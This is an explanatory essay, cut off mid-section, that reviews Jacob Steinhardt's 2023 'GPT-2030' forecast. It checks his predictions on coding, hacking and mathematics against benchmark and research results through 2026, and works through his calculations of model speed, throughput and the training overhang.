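# Jacob Steinhardt's forecast "What will GPT-2030 look like?"

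## The forecast and the prediction contests that came before it

Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning (building computer programs that learn from data). On 7 June 2023 he published a forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, on his blog Bounded Regret. It describes GPT2030, a hypothetical large language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes its own) with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for such models in 2030.

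OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and many people were surprised by how well it could program and write. Steinhardt's explanation was that people tend to look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which leads them to guess too low in a fast-moving field. He had publicly made the same mistake about AI and mathematics, and two years of forecasting contests gave him evidence that it was common.

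### The five predictions

Two units recur in the forecast. A token is the piece of text a language model reads or writes in one step, which Steinhardt takes as three quarters of a word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers count FLOPs to measure what it costs to train or run a model. His predictions for GPT2030 were these:

1. It would probably be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at protein engineering.
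2. It would get through words 5 times as fast as a person thinks [0.5 to 20 times]. Its owner could push that to 125 times by paying five times as much per FLOP.
3. The organisation that trained it would have enough computing power to run copies of it for 1.8 million human-years of work [0.4 to 10 million]. A human-year here means the tokens a person would "think" in a year at 500 a minute, without a break. At 5 times human speed the copies would finish all of it in 2.4 months.
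4. The copies would share what each of them learned, which adds up to 2,500 human-years of learning in a day.
5. Its training would include unfamiliar kinds of data, possibly molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. It might then form concepts that people do not have.

The brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's expectations. He gave the true value a one in four chance each of falling below or above its bracket, so half of all such results should land outside. The median is the 50th percentile, with even odds on either side. Steinhardt thought the brackets were probably too narrow, because he had worked through only what he mainly expected to happen and did not allow for developments he had not considered. Even with this uncertainty, he doubted that the real system would be "GPT-4 but a bit better".

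### The Hypermind contest

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to how accurate their probabilities are. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

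Two of the benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something v2, a model has to recognise what is happening in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 it has to recognise pictures altered to fool it. The other two, MATH and MMLU, are better remembered. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group helped to create, contains problems from high-school mathematics contests. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, up to professional level, and blind guessing earns about 25%.

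The best model in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, which struck Steinhardt as wild. He was not sure that his own range would have reached 50%.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. The MATH result was within two points of the forecast for 2025. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than predicted. Robustness improved more slowly than predicted, with the best models falling short of the 70.4% forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10.

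Nearly all of the MATH surprise came from one system. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. Had Google waited a day, the forecasters would have been slightly too *optimistic* about MATH that year. Much of the size of the miss was therefore luck, and the miss on MMLU, where several models in a row had raised the score, is probably better evidence.

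The errors may not simply reflect a poor choice of forecasters. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which would make anyone look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and it gave roughly a one in four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, because he had thought Hypermind's numbers aggressive and was more bullish than most of his colleagues. No researcher had registered predictions that could settle this.

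### First-order forecasting

Steinhardt was already teaching a remedy before the Minerva surprise gave him a painful example of why it was needed. His lecture notes for a Berkeley course, *Forecasting zeroth and first order*, seem to date from late 2021, since a companion note for the same course, *Base rates and reference classes*, is dated 3 November 2021.

The names come from approximation in mathematics. A zeroth-order forecast assumes the world stays roughly as it is. For example, one might guess that a homework assignment will take the average time of the last few. A first-order forecast assumes the *rate of change* stays roughly as it is. If a score is y and has been rising by r points a month, the forecast for h months ahead is y + r × h. The same rule predicts exponential growth when applied to the logarithm of a quantity.

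A forecast made by extending a trend depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster chooses. In February 2020, a line through the number of available intensive-care beds would have predicted an uneventful spring, while a line through the logarithm of Covid cases would have predicted something closer to what happened. Trends can also slow or stop. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace the company would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a later version of the notes, adds an example from AI. The computing power used in the largest experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, but the record then rose from 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to only 2.53 × 10²⁴ in about a year, closer to a doubling. Steinhardt nonetheless thought that most people underestimate how long trends last.

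The 2023 post uses "zeroth-order" more loosely, to describe the habit of taking today's best system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that even a proper zeroth-order forecast would have helped many people, because many who were astonished by ChatGPT would already have been impressed by text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model with a less friendly interface, if they had looked at it.

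### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt urged researchers to record numerical forecasts. He did so himself in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which grew out of a one-hour exercise with his research group. The post shows how the forecasts were reached.

MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would give 85.1%. Steinhardt expected a lower score because on other benchmarks a huge early jump had usually given way to slower gains. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its old pace, which gives 71%. He also estimated the gains from possible improvements to Minerva. A better way of choosing among many sampled answers might easily add 8 points and conceivably 25, and more training on mathematical text perhaps 5. With the other improvements he listed, the median gain was 21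 points, which again gives 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He finally raised his median to 73% because the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 74%.

For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models had complementary strengths. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva beat it by 20.1 points on science and mathematics, which account for 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with both strengths would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or about 6.7 points, and reach 74.2% without any new ideas. Adding a year of progress at three quarters of the past rate gave 85%. A more cautious count of available improvements gave 79%, and he settled on 82%.

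| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median for June 2023 (as of July 2022) | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was a little high on MATH and a little low on MMLU, with both results well within range. Without his correction for slowing, the trend line would have overshot the MATH result by more than 15 points.

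When Steinhardt scored these forecasts in the summer of 2023, he checked the reasoning as well as the totals. The new MATH record belonged to a version of GPT-4 tuned on mathematics. He guessed that about 5 points of the gain came from GPT-4's size, 4 from a better balance between size and training data, 2 from more data overall, and 8 from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, with 1 point lost because the model had seen less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. Most of these factors were on his 2022 list in some form. He had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data too, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respect. He called the MATH reasoning good but not great, and noted that he had a sample of two.

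Steinhardt also ranked the forecasters. He put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, with a slight edge to Metaculus. He placed the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, third. The tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, were fourth. Hypermind came last because of its MMLU forecast, though it did better than Steinhardt on MATH.

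The evidence for that middle part of the ranking was weaker. The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants against Metaculus' latest forecast for 2024 instead of a real result. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

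### How the later questions came out

Results have since supported his ranking of those two groups. In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 169 participants on the 38 questions (of 172) that had been resolved by then. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, reports that the experts had given a probability of 21.4% to the MATH outcome and 25% to the MMLU outcome, while the superforecasters had given 9.3% and 7.2%. Across four AI questions, including ones on a reading benchmark and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

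Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that barely move, so the result is not clear support for first-order forecasting. An algorithm that predicted no change at all also beat the individuals.

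The contest's own final questions have a messier ending. Metaculus had set up copies of them, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Both closed in June 2025 and still awaited resolution that autumn. The nearest official figure comes from a separate question, Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% for a date six months later. Even the Metaculus crowd of July 2022, with Minerva's result in front of it, had expected only 88% by June 2025. (The crowd on the separate question finished at 95%, but OpenAI's o1 model had already scored about that in September 2024, so this took little foresight.)

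Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, so it isn't safe to assume that their forecasts are too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with results on five newer benchmarks. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%). It was far too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62%, 82%) and too high on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified (88%, 80.9%). A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy summarised in a later review, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to come faster than it did.

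### From the contests to GPT2030

Steinhardt published the GPT2030 post three weeks before the June 2023 questions closed, so he scored his own forecasts too late to inform it. He reused his method from July 2022, which was to measure the past rate of progress, extend it, and look for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

Steinhardt had more evidence for some predictions than for others. Coding and mathematics had benchmarks, so he could extrapolate the scores and compare his view with Metaculus. No benchmark measures how many copies of a model a company will be able to run, so he based his predictions about speed, copies and shared learning on calculations from the measured speed of 2023 models and projections of hardware and training compute. For some questions he had neither benchmarks nor calculations of this kind. For example, he called his estimate of how long GPT2030 could work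 before a person had to correct it a "(very rough) guess". His forecasting record is most relevant to the benchmark predictions, but it covered only two questions, one year ahead, and the post looked seven years ahead.

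## Coding, hacking and mathematics: predictions from benchmark trends

Steinhardt's first prediction was that GPT2030 would probably be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He could extrapolate from benchmark scores for coding and mathematics, but had none for hacking. He also used "superhuman" rather loosely. In coding, he meant a score that only the very best people would reach. In mathematics, he meant that GPT2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems that others had stated precisely.

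### Coding

His evidence in 2023 came from three sets of coding problems, each harder than the last. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on problems that appeared after its training data ended. On Codeforces, which hosts contests for serious competitors, GPT-4 did less well, but DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the median competitor. On APPS, a benchmark with even harder problems, AlphaCode solved 7.8%, and Parsel, a method in which a language model breaks each problem into small functions, solved 25.5%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2027 for a score of 80% on APPS.

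That date seems to come from Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), where the median forecast has been April 2027 at one time and May 2027 at another. Probably few people still report APPS scores, because AI systems have since won a much harder contest. In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the top contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. This change was fast, given that no AI had won a Codeforces contest in 2024, an outcome to which Metaculus forecasters had given a 1% chance in *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024).

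Progress on real programs was less complete. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 small problems that programmers reported in existing Python software, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Together, the models that Epoch AI had run on it solved 87% of the problems, so each model still failed to fix some that another could.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code made with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Lean is a language for mathematical proofs, and its checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Programmers rarely get such clear feedback on ordinary software, so this is better evidence about mathematics than about a software engineer's daily work.

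### Hacking

Steinhardt predicted superhuman hacking because the skill should improve along with coding and because models can search large amounts of code for weaknesses more conscientiously than people can. He originally linked to an article as evidence that ChatGPT had already produced advanced malware. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that this kind of malware was not very advanced and that the article mostly sketched a design. Steinhardt removed the link, leaving the prediction based almost entirely on inference.

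The inference held up better than many explicit forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the year. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions that a model has to complete without hints. The best score was 35% at the time of the survey, and the median forecast was 20 points below the eventual 82%.

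These forecasters were not generally sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes of the error. Some respondents had argued only that the benchmark looked hard instead of extending the existing trend, the habit Steinhardt wrote his post to correct. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

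A score of 82% on competition tasks does not show that a model is better than the best human hackers. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports stronger evidence from 2026, when models found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades. This closely fits Steinhardt's second reason and shows that AI can search more thoroughly than people have. It does not show how a model would compare with a top expert on a single difficult target.

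### Mathematics contests

For mathematics, Steinhardt started from Minerva's score of 50% on the MATH benchmark, which he thought was better than most human competitors would do. Scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year, and he saw several easy ways to improve them further: fewer arithmetic errors, better step-by-step reasoning, better data, and autoformalisation (translating ordinary mathematics into code that a computer can check).

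Metaculus forecast 92% on MATH by 2025, slightly below the actual 94.8%. Its forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, was much too slow. The median year for an AI gold medal was 2028, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. All of them failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Ajeya Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad. In January she had given about an 80% chance that AI would solve that year's hardest problem. By August she thought mathematics was clearly well ahead of her predictions, while video and logistics were roughly on track.

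School-level benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the best models. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) describe MATH as largely saturated and suspect that some of its problems have leaked into training data. They asked general-purpose models to prove lemmas, the intermediate results in a mathematical argument, taken from papers posted within a single week. In September 2025 the models scored between 7% and 12.3%. About nine months later the best scored 40.8%. Another language model marked the proofs. Human experts reviewed a sample of those it accepted in the first round and agreed that 67% to 83% were correct, so the true scores were probably somewhat lower.

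### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

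The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. In an earlier test under fixed conditions, Epoch AI gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, solved 3%, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI designed the test because companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how much they spent or how much human experts helped. These low rates help predict how a model will do on a given problem, but they are weak evidence against superhuman ability, since mathematicians had not solved these problems either.

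Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a long-standing problem about how waves behave. On 20 November, Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean, which prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Their locations help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

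The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They needed to establish four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, which experts in Lean and number theory had already checked.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
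3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Few people had expected this so soon. Williams reports that the well-known mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions with million-dollar prizes. OpenAI had solved another, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. Even after that, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

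The autumn's results involved very different amounts of human help. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to reporting summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### The combinatorics test

Steinhardt gave a 50% chance to a testable version of his claim about professional mathematicians. GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would try to prove the same five theorems, picked at random from the Electronic Journal of Combinatorics, which covers the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. GPT2030 would have to prove a larger share of them than the median faculty member, and take less than the median time on the ones it proved.

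Nobody seems to have run this test. Steinhardt did not say how long the professors could work, or whether the theorems had to be too recent for the model to have seen their proofs. The comparison favours the model, because most mathematics professors do not specialise in combinatorics.

The nearest substitute is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight. They also tried each candidate on several existing models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work. The selected problems are therefore probably harder for AI than theorems drawn at random from a journal. In the third round, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, each system had 24 hours and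 no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, is software that calls several companies' models many times and checks their work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among ProofCouncil's components. Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system.

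First Proof had no human contestants, so we have to guess how many theorems professors would prove. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's 70% success rate carried over to five independent theorems from the journal. The model would do better than the median professor about 84% of the time if that professor proved two, and 53% of the time if they proved three. A professor from another field who hadn't done weeks of reading might well prove fewer than two.

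Combinatorics may be one of AI's weaker areas. On *ComBench* (2026), a set of 100 olympiad-level combinatorics problems, the best model averaged 65.4% in June. Problems that ask for a construction or a proof that something exists were consistently the hardest. On *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which uses proofs from recent papers in the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science, the strongest single model solved 68%. Both results are for models older than October's.

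The best systems of late 2026 would probably pass Steinhardt's test, so his 50% probability for 2030 now looks too low. Speed should be the easier condition to meet, since First Proof had a 24-hour limit and the results in OpenAI's release took about three hours of computing each.

### Do language models only learn shortcuts?

In June 2023 Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher at MIT, argued on Twitter that transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-4 and most other large language models, would not reach the superhuman skill Steinhardt predicted. Tan did not dispute his predictions of faster models and many parallel copies.

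Tan cited three papers. One found that transformers could not learn certain kinds of formal language, and the other two found that transformers learned shortcuts to multi-step and recursive problems instead of the general procedure. For example, a child who has learned long multiplication can use it on numbers of any length. A model might instead match pieces of the question to worked examples it has seen, which succeeds on familiar questions but fails on longer ones.

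More data would not necessarily help. A large enough network can fit any collection of examples with many special rules, so it can perform well on them without learning the general method. To prevent this, Tan thought one would have to either restrict the network's size or supervise each step so closely that one might as well program the procedure by hand.

Among the replies, a user called Teortaxes pointed out that the proven limits did not apply to transformers as people use them, since even simple software around a model makes it more capable. A model that can run code, for example, doesn't need to multiply numbers itself, and Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to use tools. The researcher Asa Cooper Stickland thought the field had a decent chance of finding something better than the transformer within seven years. Tan answered that Steinhardt should then state that his forecast depended on new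 algorithms. This criticism was only partly fair, because Steinhardt's list of easy improvements in mathematics included better reasoning and better data as well as size.

Tan was wrong about the outcome but had a better case on the method, because making models bigger was not enough. Peyronnet and colleagues credit the gains in mathematics mainly to larger collections of mathematical text and to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and whatever reasoning led to correct answers is strengthened. 80,000 Hours credits reinforcement learning with turning models that "could hardly multiply two numbers" into winners of coding competitions by early 2025. Tan had not allowed for this way around the problem, in which nobody has to spell out the steps.

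It is less clear whether the models now use general procedures or a very large stock of good shortcuts. The referees in First Proof's June round saw some of what Tan described. Abouzaid and colleagues report that systems did best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved one problem by adapting its contributor's earlier proof of a similar theorem. Solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

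The October results are harder to explain as matching. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's model had used one of his favourite techniques to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which require just one well-chosen case, and most of the others were general proofs. Even if the model still used shortcuts to get these results, they have not kept AI below the level of human mathematicians.

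### Checkable tasks and whole jobs

Steinhardt predicted superhuman performance at "various specific tasks", and warned against thinking of GPT2030 as a sped-up human. By that standard, AI has already met his prediction for proving stated theorems and for contest programming, and probably for finding software vulnerabilities. A computer can check the answers in all three areas, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning.

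A mathematician's job includes choosing questions, inventing definitions and explaining results. Abouzaid and colleagues consider new conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but have not yet proposed a way to measure whether AI can produce good ones. People still did much of the choosing in 2026. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and the checking code. The human author decided which problems to work on and when to give up, and caught a substantial number of Claude's errors.

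Explanation is the weakest measured part of AI mathematics. In its October round, First Proof found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores, which mostly reflected poor writing. In an extreme case, written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. Mathematicians have not yet worked out what the proof's new ideas are.

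Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to messier work. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra had used wedding planning as one of her harder forecasts for 2026. In August, on Planned Obsolescence, she judged that AI was still very far from managing it, because agents lacked the reliability and judgement for a real project of that size.

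## Speed, copies and shared learning: predictions calculated from hardware and compute

Steinhardt published the calculations behind his predictions about speed, copies and shared learning, so other people could check them and find mistakes.

### How fast people think

Steinhardt first needed a human speed for comparison. People speak about 160 words a minute, read about 300, and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. Thinking speed is harder to measure because people mostly think in fragments. Steinhardt used Korba's (2016) estimate of 380 words a minute for this fragmentary inner speech, which is about 500 tokens a minute at three quarters of a word per token.

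Korba's number rises to about 4,200 words a minute if you expand the fragments into full sentences. By that measure, a model at five times Steinhardt's yardstick would think at less than half human speed. Steinhardt also suspected that the true ratio was closer to two tokens per word, which would raise the yardstick to 760 tokens a minute.

The measure also gives every word equal weight. The models of 2023 were wordy, so each word contributed less than a word of human thought. But they were writing finished text, including code and arguments with references, which takes people much longer than thinking the same number of words.

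### From GPT-4 to five times human speed

In April 2023 Lev McKinney timed several models for Steinhardt by asking them to count upwards. He measured their steady speed separately from the delay before they started. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 1,641. By the time Steinhardt published in June, GPT-4 had sped up to about 720 tokens a minute.

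Larger models are slower. Among the open models McKinney tested, one with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) ran about a quarter as fast. Better chips and software make models faster. Steinhardt spent more than ten hours on the data and was still very uncertain which effect would be larger. He settled on a median forecast of 5 times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, partly because he thought customers would gain little from faster models.

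### Buying speed with throughput

Serial speed is how fast one copy writes, and throughput is how many tokens a set of chips produces per second across all copies. Steinhardt thought an owner could gain a lot of one by giving up comparatively little of the other.

To generate each new token, a model runs once through all its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying a matrix, a large grid of numbers, by a batch of inputs from different requests. Engineers can split the matrix into square blocks and give each chip one block.

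Halving the width and height of every block, and the batch size too, leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic, because the arithmetic depends on all three. The chip still has a quarter of the data to move, because the size of each piece of data depends on only two of them. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip finishes in a quarter of the time and leaves half its arithmetic capacity idle. More generally, cutting throughput by a factor of k makes the model k² times faster. With k = 5, a model at 5 times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second.

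If this is right, it is odd that companies don't sell much faster models. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, blames delays in the network. After each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results before the next one can start. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with N chips:

time per token = a × (√N − 1) + b / N

Here b is the time one chip would need to read the whole model from memory, and a depends on the number of layers and the delay in each message. Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the best number of Nvidia H100 chips is 26, which gives 234 tokens a second.

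Steinhardt knew that delays would matter eventually but left them out of his formula. He estimated about 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass for an 80-layer model on Nvidia's older A100 chip, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second. Erdil's full model puts the maximum for Llama 3 70B on the same chip at 132 tokens a second. In his main H100 comparison, none of the five large models could exceed 215 tokens a second, even with a small model drafting tokens for the large one to check.

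Measurements from 2026 also show that raising speed reduces throughput much more than Steinhardt expected. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) describe a system whose speed for each user rose from about 25 to 260 tokens a second while throughput per chip fell from about 5,900 to 200. Under Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold speed-up would reduce throughput about threefold, but here it fell about thirtyfold. Shan et al. also blame delay, because Nvidia's chips read two to three times as much data per second with each generation, but the wait before the data starts to arrive has not shortened.

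Software can recover some of the loss. TileRT compiles a whole model into one program that stays on the chips, which avoids starting and stopping thousands of small programs. In one test it wrote 340 tokens a second for its user, compared with 154 for each user of a conventional system on newer chips, and its throughput per chip was only a third lower. This is almost exactly the trade-off that the k² rule predicts, but the two systems used different chips and numerical precision, so the result is weak support for the rule. TileRT could also serve only one request at a time on each eight-chip server.

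### Speeds in 2026

Most of the fastest services instead use chips built to move less data. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's parameters in memory on the chip. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an OpenAI model on these chips writes up to 750 tokens a second, though only selected customers could use it when it launched in August. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for autumn 2026 shows that ordinary services are slower. Multiplying tokens per second by 60 and dividing by 500 gives the multiple of human speed.

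| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–65 | 7–8 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 79 | 9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 10 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 97 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5 on TileRT, short inputs | 494 | 59 | Shan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | Er |
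| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 200 | Artificial Analysis |

Leading models' ordinary speeds have therefore already passed Steinhardt's median forecast of 5 times human speed, and are well within his range of 0.5 to 20 times. These speeds vary over time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists Astra at only 54 tokens a second at the same effort setting, or 6.5 times human speed.

Celeris-1 exceeds 125 times human speed, but it is not among the most capable models. Among strong models, the Ultrafast service comes closest to that speed. Faster services are planned. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second, or 360 times human speed. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that even this is far from the physical limits. Its example is a program that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote in about 1.5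 seconds. It suggests that smaller networks, terser programming languages and chips with the model built into their circuits might together cut this time to about 10 milliseconds.

Writing tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same amount. Er reports that Ultrafast writes 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 but answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam only about 7 times as fast. Models now also think a lot before they answer. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 took nearly 11 minutes to begin its reply in Artificial Analysis' tests. If it was thinking at its usual speed, that is about two hours of thought at the human rate.

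### The training overhang

Training a model takes far more computing than producing one token with it. Whoever trained the model will usually still have the chips and can use them to run copies of it. Steinhardt used the term "training overhang" for the amount of work these copies could do.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, and each forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. The training compute is therefore enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, each producing one token. At 500 tokens a minute, a human-year is about 263 million tokens, so those passes would produce roughly 3,400 human-years of tokens.

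He projected the number to 2030 in four steps:

1. Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had projected training runs of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs by 2030, and Metaculus had forecast 2.3 × 10²⁷ for the start of 2031. Steinhardt took the geometric mean, about 10²⁸, which he counted as 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.
2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a finding by DeepMind about how to spend training compute, a model's size and its training data should grow together. Each then grows with the square root of the compute. The overhang depends on the amount of data, so it grows by √33,000, or about 180. That gives 620,000 human-years.
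3. GPT-3 was about four times larger than the scaling law recommends. A smaller model would have been cheaper to run, which raises the estimate to 2.5 million.
4. Developers might run out of good text. In a pessimistic case the overhang would grow only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If models generated much of their own training data, it might grow 300-fold, because producing and filtering the data also takes compute. Steinhardt guessed 100-fold and gave a final figure of 1.8 million.

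The last step contains a small error. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives about 1.4 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take a factor of 132 instead of 100. The error hardly matters because his range, 0.4 to 10 million, is so wide.

A human-year here counts all 8,760 hours in a year, while someone with a full-time job works about 2,000, so 1.8 million human-years is nearly 8 million years of full-time work. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (rosehadshar, 2024) therefore equates Steinhardt's forecast to the work of about 40 million people over 2.4 months.

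### How long the work would take
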